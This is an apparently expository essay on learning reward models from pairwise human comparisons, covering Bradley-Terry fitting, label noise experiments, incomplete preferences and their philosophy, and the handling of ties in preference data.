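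When hidden context drives the choices, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited labels and equal sampling of all pairs. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps scores finite. An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

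This can produce an order that few people would expect. The example below uses numbers from one of their proofs, with three unrecorded versions of an annotation screen as the hidden context. Each row shows how much annotators using one version value each of three answers.

| Share of labels | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

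A has the highest average value, at 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But B beats C in 90% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A. Fitting the formula to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B a score about 0.15 higher than A's, even though A wins most of their direct comparisons.

The result also depends on how often the developer samples each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that when no scores can reproduce all the preference rates, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. In this example, A moves into first place once A–B comparisons are more than 1.5 times as common as each of the other pairs. When they are three times as common, A leads by about 0.18.

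If a developer dropped C from the comparisons because it is plainly weak, the order of A and B would reverse, even though nobody's judgment of either had changed. The fitting procedure creates this dependence on C. It is not a context effect in the annotators' choices, because they never saw three answers together.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by their average value if hidden influences vary each answer's value independently and with the same distribution, and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary lapses of attention might come close to varying values in this way, but an interface that favours long answers does not, because it affects some answers more than others.

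In general, no method can recover annotators' average values from choices of this kind. Suppose half of annotators value B 3 points more than A and half value it 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In another population, half value B 1 point more and half value it 3 points less, so B is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split their choices evenly between A and B, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. The average may not be the right target anyway, since using it assumes that different people's values share a scale.

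### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model by randomly reversing some of the labels in a training set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million parameters (DeBERTa) and 2 billion (Gemma), with 0% to 50% of the labels reversed, and repeated each condition with several random seeds. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

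The reward margin, the average amount by which the model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, fell fastest. A fitted curve placed the halfway point of this decline at 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the chosen answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of labels. For the smaller model, accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed.

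The formula explains much of this difference. Reversing a random fraction $s$ of labels changes a preference rate $p$ to a new rate $p'$, where

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

If 10% of labels are reversed, an answer preferred in 90% of comparisons is labeled as preferred in 82%, and one preferred in 60% is labeled as preferred in 58%. The reward gaps shrink from 2.2 to 1.5 and from 0.41 to 0.32, but the same answer stays ahead in each pair. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it should hardly change if there is enough data.

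A smaller margin may do little harm. If every gap halved, the effect on the ideal trained model would be the same as doubling $\beta$, and the developer could cancel it by halving $\beta$. Changes in how answers are ranked are more worrying, and Wu found some. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from its counterpart trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained separately on clean labels would presumably disagree on some pairs too, so the reversed labels may not account for all 11%. Reversing labels also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

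Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing them by margin. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, and the smaller model disagreed with the clean one on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal and raised disagreement to 40%, close to the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random. Close pairs are also where a small influence from the interface is most likely to change a click. But such an influence would change only some of those labels, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group, so this test is closer to a worst case.

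To test whether these changes would affect an AI system's output, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from the first one alone, then from the first two, and so on up to all 64. The clean reward model then scored the picks. As the share of reversed labels grew, choosing from more answers helped less, and with half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but this was inevitable because the highest of 64 scores is almost always above a single score, whatever the scores measure.

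The judge in this test was a reward model trained on Anthropic's original labels, and the test labels came from the same source. If Anthropic's interface pushed annotators towards one kind of answer, that bias is in both the "clean" model and the test set, and none of these experiments could detect it.

Random reversals approximate some of the effects described in earlier sections fairly well. They resemble a randomised position effect, because both pull preference rates towards 50%. They are also equivalent to non-attitudes, if people with no view click at random. A random click matches any given label half the time, so random clicks in a third of the data have the same effect as reversing a sixth of the labels. Random reversals are less suitable for modelling a consistent push, which can reverse a preference order that they would only weaken. No one knows what rate of reversal would be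 realistic, because Wu's swap experiment with annotators did not measure one.

### Are unstable choices just weak preferences?

A defender of the standard method can accept all of this without seeing a deep problem. On this view, someone who chooses A in 60% of presentations has a weak preference for A, and a reward gap of 0.4 describes it well. If the choices also depend on position, mood or wording, statisticians can add terms for them to the model.

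Ghafouri and colleagues accept that weak preferences can be worth training on, but object that this view misses two cases. The person may have no preference, or the choices may follow features such as wording and order, which the reward model should not learn. They also found that inconsistent annotators tended to be permissive, and they argue that standard noise models are badly suited to this pattern. That is a good argument against assuming symmetric noise, but a weaker one against a model with a separate term for how strict each annotator is.

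Terms of this kind have a long history outside AI. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) lists extensions of the formula for ties, order effects and the home advantage in sport. Statisticians can separate the home advantage from a team's strength because teams play both at home and away. Similarly, if a dataset records which answer was on the left, which the usual triple does not, a developer can estimate the position effect and recover the true gap of 0.4 instead of 0.38.

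When every label is a click, a reward model cannot separate the effect of clicking from people's preferences between responses. Collecting ratings as well would only partly solve this. Suppose A's score minus B's is −0.6 according to the clicks and 0.4 according to the ratings. A model with a term for the response mode will correctly estimate a difference of 1.0 between the two modes. But it cannot determine whether clicking pushes people towards B or rating pushes them towards A, because both explanations fit the data equally well.

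Some methods try to break this tie with a small set of trusted labels. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a few clean labels are enough to estimate how often annotators' recorded choices differ from their true preferences. If $\mu$ is the chance that a preference for A becomes a click on B, and $\nu$ the chance of the opposite error, the true rate is

$$p_{\text{true}}=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

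In the earlier example, correcting the observed rate of 35% with $\mu=0.41$ and $\nu=0$ recovers the true rate of 60%. These error rates can differ between pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most corrections assume uniform rates, although ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

The harder problem is deciding which labels are clean. A careful second reading is a reasonable standard when an annotator has misread an answer. But if clicks and careful ratings rank two poems in opposite orders, calling the ratings clean assumes the disputed claim that they reflect preferences better than clicks do.

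Repeating comparisons avoids the need for trusted labels, and it solves part of the problem. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider users who value answers differently and a developer who wants the order of average values. One comparison from each user can give the wrong order however many users take part, for the same reason that pushes averaging zero can reverse a result. Their solution relies on writing a user's score gap as a series:

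$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The chance that A wins $k$ comparisons in a row is $p^k$, so estimating the $k$th term takes $k$ comparisons by the same user on the same task. A single comparison gives only the first term, and each repeat adds another. The terms shrink quickly, so the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

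This is consistent with Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility result, because each person in their example chooses the same way every time, so repeating a comparison gives no information about strength of preference. Aiyer and Shao assume that people waver, that they waver more when the gap in value between the options is small, and that each repeat is independent of the last. An annotator who remembers their first choice and sticks to it violates the independence assumption. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. If the interface biases every repeat in the same way, the method gives a very precise estimate of the true gap plus that bias.

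A reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, instead of one, can at least show a developer that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel half so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture.

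The ranges also helped when the researchers tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers, rather than the model, decided which standard should prevail when they chose to be cautious about answers on which the standards conflicted.

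Using a larger reward model does not remove the need for better data. Dong, Yu and Poupart show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that a model able to distinguish more answers loses less information about each pair but has to fit more circular majorities. In their experiments, total error was often lowest for representations of intermediate size.

The noise-model reply therefore holds when an influence varies from label to label, the dataset records it, and the developer assigns it without regard to the answers. Position on the screen can meet all three conditions. A response mode can too if the developer assigns it at random, but someone must still decide which mode's ranking to train on. For annotators with no view, a noise model can estimate how often they click at random and give their labels less weight, but they have no preference for it to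 recover.

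## Incomplete preferences and how they differ from indifference

Some annotators struggle to choose between two answers because they have no view, and others because they care about two things that conflict. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their short story is ready to send to a magazine. Answer A is candid and explains why the ending fails. Answer B is kind, praising the dialogue and suggesting one more draft. An annotator reads both carefully and prefers neither.

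An annotator with no preference between answers A and B may be indifferent, which means judging them exactly equally good. One way to test this is to replace A with A+, the same answer with a clearer example of what is wrong with the ending. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would have to be better than B, because it is better than A. An annotator who prefers A+ to A but still has no preference between A+ and B is therefore not indifferent between A and B, and their preferences are incomplete.

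Incomplete preferences can still rank many pairs. The same annotator might prefer B to an abusive version of A, and would prefer an answer as candid as A and as kind as B over either A or B.

### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this reasoning to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. In a 1974 example by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, a woman is offered money for her virtue. She does not prefer $1,000 to her virtue, or her virtue to $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she still does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue. In Joseph Raz's 1986 example, neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist is better than the other, and a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one.

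The argument assumes a form of transitivity in which anyone who prefers A+ to A, and is indifferent between A and B, also prefers A+ to B. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that someone who is sure preferences are complete can run the argument backwards. On that view, an annotator who does not rank A and B must be indifferent between them, so transitivity fails. Raleigh mentions an empirical study by Messerli and Reuter (2016), which suggests that a large majority of people would violate transitivity in such cases.

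The objection that indifference may not be transitive works if indifference is understood loosely. A person who can't taste one extra grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next, which has one more grain, yet prefer the first cup to the hundredth. The objection is much weaker if indifference means exact equality. If A is exactly as good as B, it is hard to see how A+, a slightly improved A, could be better than A without also being better than B. Anyone who wants to score answers has a problem either way, because numerical scores produce a ranking that is both complete and transitive.

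van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out which kind of transitivity each version of the test requires. Researchers can make A slightly worse instead of slightly better, for example by adding a typing error, and check whether the annotator now prefers B. That version needs a different condition, that someone who is indifferent between B and A, and prefers A to its flawed copy, also prefers B to the copy. The annotator in the story example has no preference between B and either version of A, and in that case any one of three forms of transitivity is enough to show that some pair has no ranking.

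Anyone running the test should show the answers two at a time, since a slightly worse copy of A could act as a decoy.

### Four explanations of the same pattern

The annotator may have a ranking without knowing it. Donald Regan defends this view and holds that a rational person in such a case should report only uncertainty about which option is better. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies with a choice between a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea. Someone who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. People have special authority over what tastes better to them, so it is odd to insist that one drink does taste better to this person, or that the two are exactly equal, but that the person cannot find out which is true.

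Whether Chang's reply applies to annotation depends on what annotators are asked. Annotators choosing the answer they would like to receive are in much the same position as the coffee drinker, but if they are asked which answer would most help the user, they may just lack information, such as whether blunt criticism would make this writer revise the story or abandon it.

On Raz's view, the two options are incomparable. The claims that A is better, that B is better and that they are equally good are all false, and there is nothing more to find out.

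Chang accepts those three denials but argues that the options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation called parity. Her argument can be applied to the story example by weakening A's candour in small steps until the answer is nearly useless. That version is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Chang's premise is that, between such different items, a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, undoing the steps one by one never makes the pair incomparable, and the original A is comparable with B as well. Boot rejects the premise and defends Raz's reading. The premise resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, which leads to absurd results when repeated, but Chang argues that the resemblance is misleading.

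John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Broome's argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which several philosophers have published counterexamples. Elson, however, defends the vagueness view without that principle.

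The test cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because each allows someone to prefer A+ to A while preferring neither of them to B. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the annotator is ignorant, more information about the user may reveal a ranking. If "better" is vague, a developer can define it more strictly, but several definitions will fit ordinary usage equally well, and some will put A first and others B. On Raz's and Chang's views, the annotator has no ranking of A and B to discover. Raz and Chang disagree about whether a person can have a justified reason for picking one option, which matters for ethics but changes little for someone collecting labels.

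### Replacing one utility function with several

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose 1947 theorem supports the use of a single utility function, accepted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equal. Many axioms of utility theory describe real people inaccurately, but in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. He asked whether it is "rational to force decisions" when choices are purely hypothetical or too complex for anyone to judge by intuition.

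Aumann showed that much of utility theory holds without the completeness axiom. A utility function can still give A+ a higher number than A whenever someone prefers A+ to A. But a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference. The function must also give B a number, which may be higher than A's even though the person does not prefer B to A.

A set of functions avoids this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

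$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ge \mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are lotteries over outcomes, $p \succsim q$ means that $p$ ranks at least as high as $q$, and $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the average utility under $p$. An answer that the user is certain to receive counts as a lottery with one outcome. Apart from transitivity, the main axioms are continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference, and independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. The theorem also requires the set of outcomes to be compact, which any finite list of answers is.

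Two functions are enough for the story example. One gives most weight to candour and the other to kindness.

| Answer | Candour function | Kindness function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 |
| A+ | 8 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 |

The annotator prefers A+ to A because A+ scores higher in both columns. The annotator does not rank A against B because A scores higher in the first column and lower in the second. Raising A to A+ narrows the gap in kindness from 6 to 5, but A+ still scores lower than B there, so the annotator does not rank those two either. If A and B were equally good, they would have the same scores in every column, and raising A's scores would put it ahead.

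Other sets also represent these preferences, though a 2002 draft of the theorem describes the set as unique in a well-defined sense. Doubling every number in a column leaves the preferences unchanged. So does adding a third column that averages the first two, because whenever both rank one answer above another, their average does too. Removing a column does change the preferences. With the candour function alone, the annotator would rank all three answers.

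Aumann's related 1962 theorem was false as stated. His 1964 correction showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as in this table, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

Sets of functions also settle a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare raised in 2010. Let B+ be a slightly better version of B, with values of 5 and 10. A coin toss will decide which answer the user receives. Under plan X, heads gives A+ and tails gives B+. Under plan Y, heads gives B and tails gives A. The annotator has no preference between A+ and B if the coin lands heads, or between B+ and A if it lands tails. Yet X guarantees an improved answer and Y does not. X averages 6.5 on the candour function and 7 on the kindness function, compared with 5.5 and 6 for Y. Because X is ahead on both, a person whose preferences fit the theorem prefers X, although comparing the plans one coin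 result at a time would not reveal this preference.

### The money-pump objection

If an annotator has no preference between A+ and B, it seems reasonable to let them choose either. The economist Amartya Sen calls this maximisation, which only requires that no available option is better than the one chosen. Optimisation is stricter, requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as every other. When A, A+ and B are all available, a maximiser may choose A+ or B but never A.

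Incomplete preferences can leave someone with a worse option when offers come one at a time. Suppose an editor can send the writer only one reply and plans to send A+. A colleague suggests replacing it with B, and the editor agrees, since neither is better. Later the colleague suggests replacing B with A, and the editor agrees for the same reason. The editor now has A, which is worse than A+. If the colleague then offers to restore A+ for a small fee, the editor has a reason to pay it, and would end up with the original reply and less money.

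This argument is weaker than the one against circular preferences, which give a person a reason to make every swap. The editor merely has no objection to the first two swaps and can avoid the loss by refusing either of them.

Philosophers have proposed several reasons for refusing to switch. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that constant switching can defeat the purpose of an option, as it would for someone who kept changing careers, and that making a choice can change what a person values. Broome argues that choosing B over A+ also means choosing B over anything worse than A+, including A. The editor may still switch to A, but only by disowning the earlier decision, since endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling. Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to stay with one by committing to it.

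Much of this advice amounts to a simple rule of refusing any option worse than one already given up. After swapping A+ for B, the editor turns down A. The rule prevents the loss without requiring the editor to rank A+ and B at the start.

Although the editor now acts exactly like someone who prefers B to A, the editor's preferences are still incomplete, because this behavior depends on which offer came first. An editor who began with a slightly better version of B and gave it up for A would later refuse B. Both editors have the same values and the same incomplete preferences, so neither refusal shows an underlying ranking of A and B.

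The rule requires a memory of past choices, and the swap experiment with chatbot answers suggested that annotators may not have one. Annotators who each see only one pair have no shared memory. The replies show that a person with incomplete preferences can act sensibly over time, which supports the claim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that rationality does not require maximising a single utility function. But the replies don't guarantee that separate choices will look sensible when pooled.

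### Paying to postpone and leaving it to chance

Ordinary choice experiments cannot detect incompleteness, because anyone who must choose will pick an option. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer ran an experiment that let people postpone choosing between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains (Danan 2005, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*). Participants came to two sessions and could commit in the first or wait until the second, with a small bonus for committing in the first.

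The bonus works like the small improvement to A. Someone who is indifferent should take it, since any extra money breaks an exact tie. Paying to wait therefore suggests that the person is not indifferent. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete, and Danan reports that the measure of incompleteness stayed stable across lotteries with different levels of risk.

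But people may postpone because they expect to discover what they want, so postponement could reflect ignorance as well as incompleteness. The design can also miss incomplete preferences, since an annotator who is certain that candour and kindness will still conflict next week gains nothing by waiting.

Another approach is to let people leave the choice to chance, for example when they choose between a bet with unknown odds and a bet with known odds. Someone with complete preferences might be indifferent at one value of the known odds, say 40%, and willing to toss a coin. At 45% they should take the bet with known odds. A person who wants the coin toss at 40%, 45% and 50% does not seem to be indifferent.

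In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants made choices that did not fit complete preferences combined with certainty independence, the standard assumption that mixing two options with the same sure outcome does not change their order. Some people with complete preferences violate this assumption because they like randomising as protection against unknown odds. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix.

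A second experiment distinguished that explanation from incompleteness. About half of the participants again fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* rules out mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference as explanations of the pattern. *Difficult Decisions* similarly finds that people whose choices fall outside what very general kinds of complete preferences can explain also tend to randomise deliberately.

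These results are stronger evidence than a count of inconsistent answers, but they come from bets with unknown odds. A person facing such a bet may be unsure about the odds rather than about what they value, whereas an annotator torn between candour and kindness is unsure about what they value.

### Letting people answer "I don't know"

In the main study of *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 participants to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same or answer that they did not know how they ranked them. They made 50 comparisons with all of these answers available and the same 50 without the "don't know" answer.

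To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and use them to pick a gamble in a question they had not seen. Answering "I don't know" excluded a comparison from the algorithm's data, so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might misrepresent their tastes.

Participants used "I don't know" in only about 3% of all comparisons, though 39% of them used it at least once. Those who used it did so an average of 3.3 times out of 50. Another 200 people compared gambles with missing or obscure information.

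| Comparison | "Exactly the same" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble with itself | 93% | under 1% |
| Ordinary pairs, first set | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary pairs, second set | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Pairs differing only in two undisclosed payoffs | 51% | 36% |
| Payoffs written as long formulas with unknowns | 6% and 11% | 48% and 51% |

People used the two answers differently, calling gambles equal when the payoffs were similar and saying they did not know when the payoffs were further apart. This fits the story example, where A and B are hard to rank because they are good in such different ways. "I don't know" was also the slowest answer, at 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a preference, although that difference could be due to chance.

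Uncertainty about the odds explained little of why participants answered "I don't know". Of those who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still gave that answer at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers ran the study with known probabilities, 37% did. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they are willing to accept.

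Nielsen and Rigotti also report that 95% of participants revealed incompleteness indirectly, by stating a preference when they could have answered "I don't know" and then making the opposite choice when forced to choose. These reversals were 14% of stated preferences. The 95% figure is weak evidence of incompleteness because each person had around 45 chances to reverse. If everyone had complete preferences but reversed a choice by random error 6% of the time, about 94% of people would reverse at least once.

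A better sign is that the questions with the most reversals were also the ones on which other people most often answered "I don't know", though hard questions may cause both more mistakes and more honest doubt. Forced choices also violated transitivity far more often, and pairs that people had called equal or unrankable accounted for about a third of those violations. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014) also found that, with real goods, people who could defer at a small cost generally made more consistent choices than people who had to choose.

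3% could be far too low for annotation. Two gambles with two payoffs each are much simpler than two replies to a nervous writer, and Nielsen and Rigotti expect more incompleteness in complicated choices. Their results with obscure payoffs don't establish this, because someone facing a formula with unknowns doesn't know what is on offer, whereas an annotator can read every word of A and B. These experiments don't measure how often annotators find chatbot answers unrankable after reading them properly.

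### Levi's account of preference reversals

Incompleteness might also explain why people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi treats hard cases as unresolved conflicts between values. Raz denies that either option is better, but for Levi, as Chang describes his view, each possible ranking remains admissible. On Levi's account, these reversals happen because people have not settled how to weigh a good chance of winning against a large prize. They have to settle it temporarily to choose a bet and again to price one, and they can settle it differently each time.

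The earlier formula for weighing payoffs against probabilities shows how this could work. Suppose someone is choosing between a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16, and every payoff weight from 0.7 to 1 is admissible for them. Depending on the weight, the safer bet is worth between $3.83 and $3.88, and the long shot between $3.00 and $4.96. Some weights favour the safer bet and others favour the long shot, so the person does not rank the two bets.

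When this person must choose between the bets, they might go by something simple, such as the chance of winning anything, and take the safer one. When selling, they might ask for an amount that is at least as good as the bet under every admissible weight. They would then ask $3.88 for the safer bet and $4.96 for the riskier one, which is a standard preference reversal because the bet they rejected gets the higher price. A cautious buyer would use the low end of each range and offer $3.83 and $3.00, which agrees with the choice.

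This version's one clear success is explaining why standard reversals were less common among Lichtenstein and Slovic's buyers than among their sellers. An account with one payoff weight for choosing and another for pricing does not predict this difference unless it adds a third weight.

But caution cannot explain the rest of the data. Buyers still reversed fairly often, and so did most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, who moved a slider up from zero. If they had stopped at the first amount within an admissible range, they would have given the long shot a low value, but they gave it a very high one.

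Levi's general account is compatible with these results, because using the slider could lead people to resolve the conflict in favour of large prizes. But the account does not predict how a given question will lead them to resolve it. Weighting accounts do make such predictions, and the experiments with eye movements and with answers in probabilities support them.

People rarely report incomplete preferences, which is another problem for Levi's account. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants said they could not rank 3% of pairs, and standard reversals are far more common than that. Different gambles might explain some of the gap, and people may not notice their own unresolved conflicts. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them. This is evidence against Levi's account but doesn't refute it, because people who have just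 settled a conflict can feel sure for a while, as the students choosing between jobs did.

On balance, the evidence favours weighting accounts as an explanation of the direction of preference reversals. It doesn't show whether people have a definite ranking within each way of asking, which is where the two kinds of account differ most. Suppose someone chooses between a safer bet and a long shot, and a researcher adjusts the prizes until the person prefers neither. If choosing fixes how much weight the person gives to the prizes and the odds, adding ten cents to either prize should make them prefer that bet, apart from random error. If the conflict is still unresolved, the person should often remain unable to rank the bets after the ten cents, or even after a somewhat larger sum.

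## What a forced choice does to an incomplete preference

An annotator who cannot rank the candid answer A and the kind answer B still has to click on one of them. Some people pick at random. Some follow a habit, such as taking the answer on the left. Others choose by one salient feature, as most of Slovic's participants did in *Consistency of choice between equally valued alternatives*.

These methods leave different traces, but most of the differences appear only when the same annotator judges the same pair twice.

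| How annotators settle the choice | A's share against B | Same annotator, same pair, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | Same answer half the time |
| Always the answer on the left, sides randomised | 50% | Always the other answer |
| Half go by candour, half by kindness | 50% | Always the same answer |
| All go by candour | 100% | Always the same answer |

If each person clicks once, the top three rows look identical. The bottom row looks like a unanimous preference for A, and repeating the comparison would only strengthen that impression.

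Forced choices can also make people look inconsistent. In *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), 56% of the 130 people who had to choose never violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, compared with 72% of the 215 who could pay a little to defer. The axiom rules out choosing one item over another from one set and then reversing that choice in a different set. Part of the gap between the groups may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

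### Fitting scores to the story example

Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of labels for each pair among A, B and A+, where A+ is A with a clearer example. Labelers choose A+ over A 95% of the time, but when either is paired with B, they choose B half the time.

At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Counting one comparison per pair, A+ wins 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 out of 2, B wins 1 and A wins 0.55. A+ is as far above B as A is below it, so we can set B's score to 0, A+'s to $d$ and A's to $-d$. Matching the wins of A+ then requires

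$$\sigma(2d)+\sigma(d)=1.45.$$

The solution is $d\approx0.66$, which gives 0.79 + 0.66.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A+ beats A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ beats B | 50% | 66% |
| B beats A | 50% | 66% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more labels would not help. To predict an even split between A and B and also between A+ and B, the model would have to give all three options the same score, but then it would also predict an even split between A and A+.

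The order of A and B in this fit depends on which other version of A is in the dataset. If the developer replaces A+ with a flawed copy of A that loses to A 95% of the time and splits evenly with B, the same calculation puts A 0.66 above B. Annotators split evenly between A and B in both datasets, yet the reward model scores B higher with A+ in the data and A higher with the flawed copy. Adding an improved version of B alongside A+ makes the scores of A and B equal again, but the model still predicts that A+ beats B 72.5% of the time.

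The size of the gap depends on the mix of comparisons. $d$ approaches 1.47 if nearly all the labels compare A+ with A, and 0 if hardly any do. Real datasets rarely contain such a neat set of three, so 0.66 is an illustration rather than an estimate of the usual error.

Optimisation then magnifies the gap. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to write any of the three, the ideal trained model writes A+ about 760 times as often as B, and B about 760 times as often as A. A developer who selects the highest-scoring candidate gets A+ whenever it is available, and B when the choice is between A and B. The system now has a consistent policy on candour and kindness, although annotators had no preference between them here.

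Training without a separate reward model leads to the same conflict. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that when annotators prefer A to B with probability $\gamma$, direct preference optimization ideally multiplies the starting ratio of A's probability to B's by $(\gamma/(1-\gamma))^{1/\beta}$. An even split leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratios of A+ to B and of B to A should therefore stay the same, and so should the ratio of A+ to A. But the 95% preference for A+ over A requires that last ratio to grow by a factor of $19^{1/\beta}$, so no set of probabilities can fit all three comparisons.

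### Why a tie button does not solve the problem

One of the papers that established AI training from human comparisons let people avoid a forced choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare the clips. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the database.

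Neither treatment works in the story example. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer has the same effect on the loss as an even split of clicks, so if every annotator calls B equal to both A and A+, the fitted scores are still 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. If the developer drops those comparisons instead, only the labels comparing A+ with A remain. They imply a gap of 2.94 between those two scores and give no information about B. The reward model still scores B, based on what it has learned from other answers, and so still ranks it against A.

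Dropping ties is common. Bansal and colleagues did it, and Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who trained on pairs with a clear winner and discarded those with similar responses. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) object that discarding incomparable pairs treats two cases alike. In one, the request is ambiguous or the annotator is confused. In the other, the annotator sees a real conflict between objectives, and the label would have shown the developer where it lies.

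Developers can instead use a model that predicts ties. Rao and Kupper's 1967 version assumes that people cannot detect a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. If A's score is $d$ above B's, then

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(B\succ A)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Davidson's 1970 version makes that chance proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both models ties are most likely when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together.

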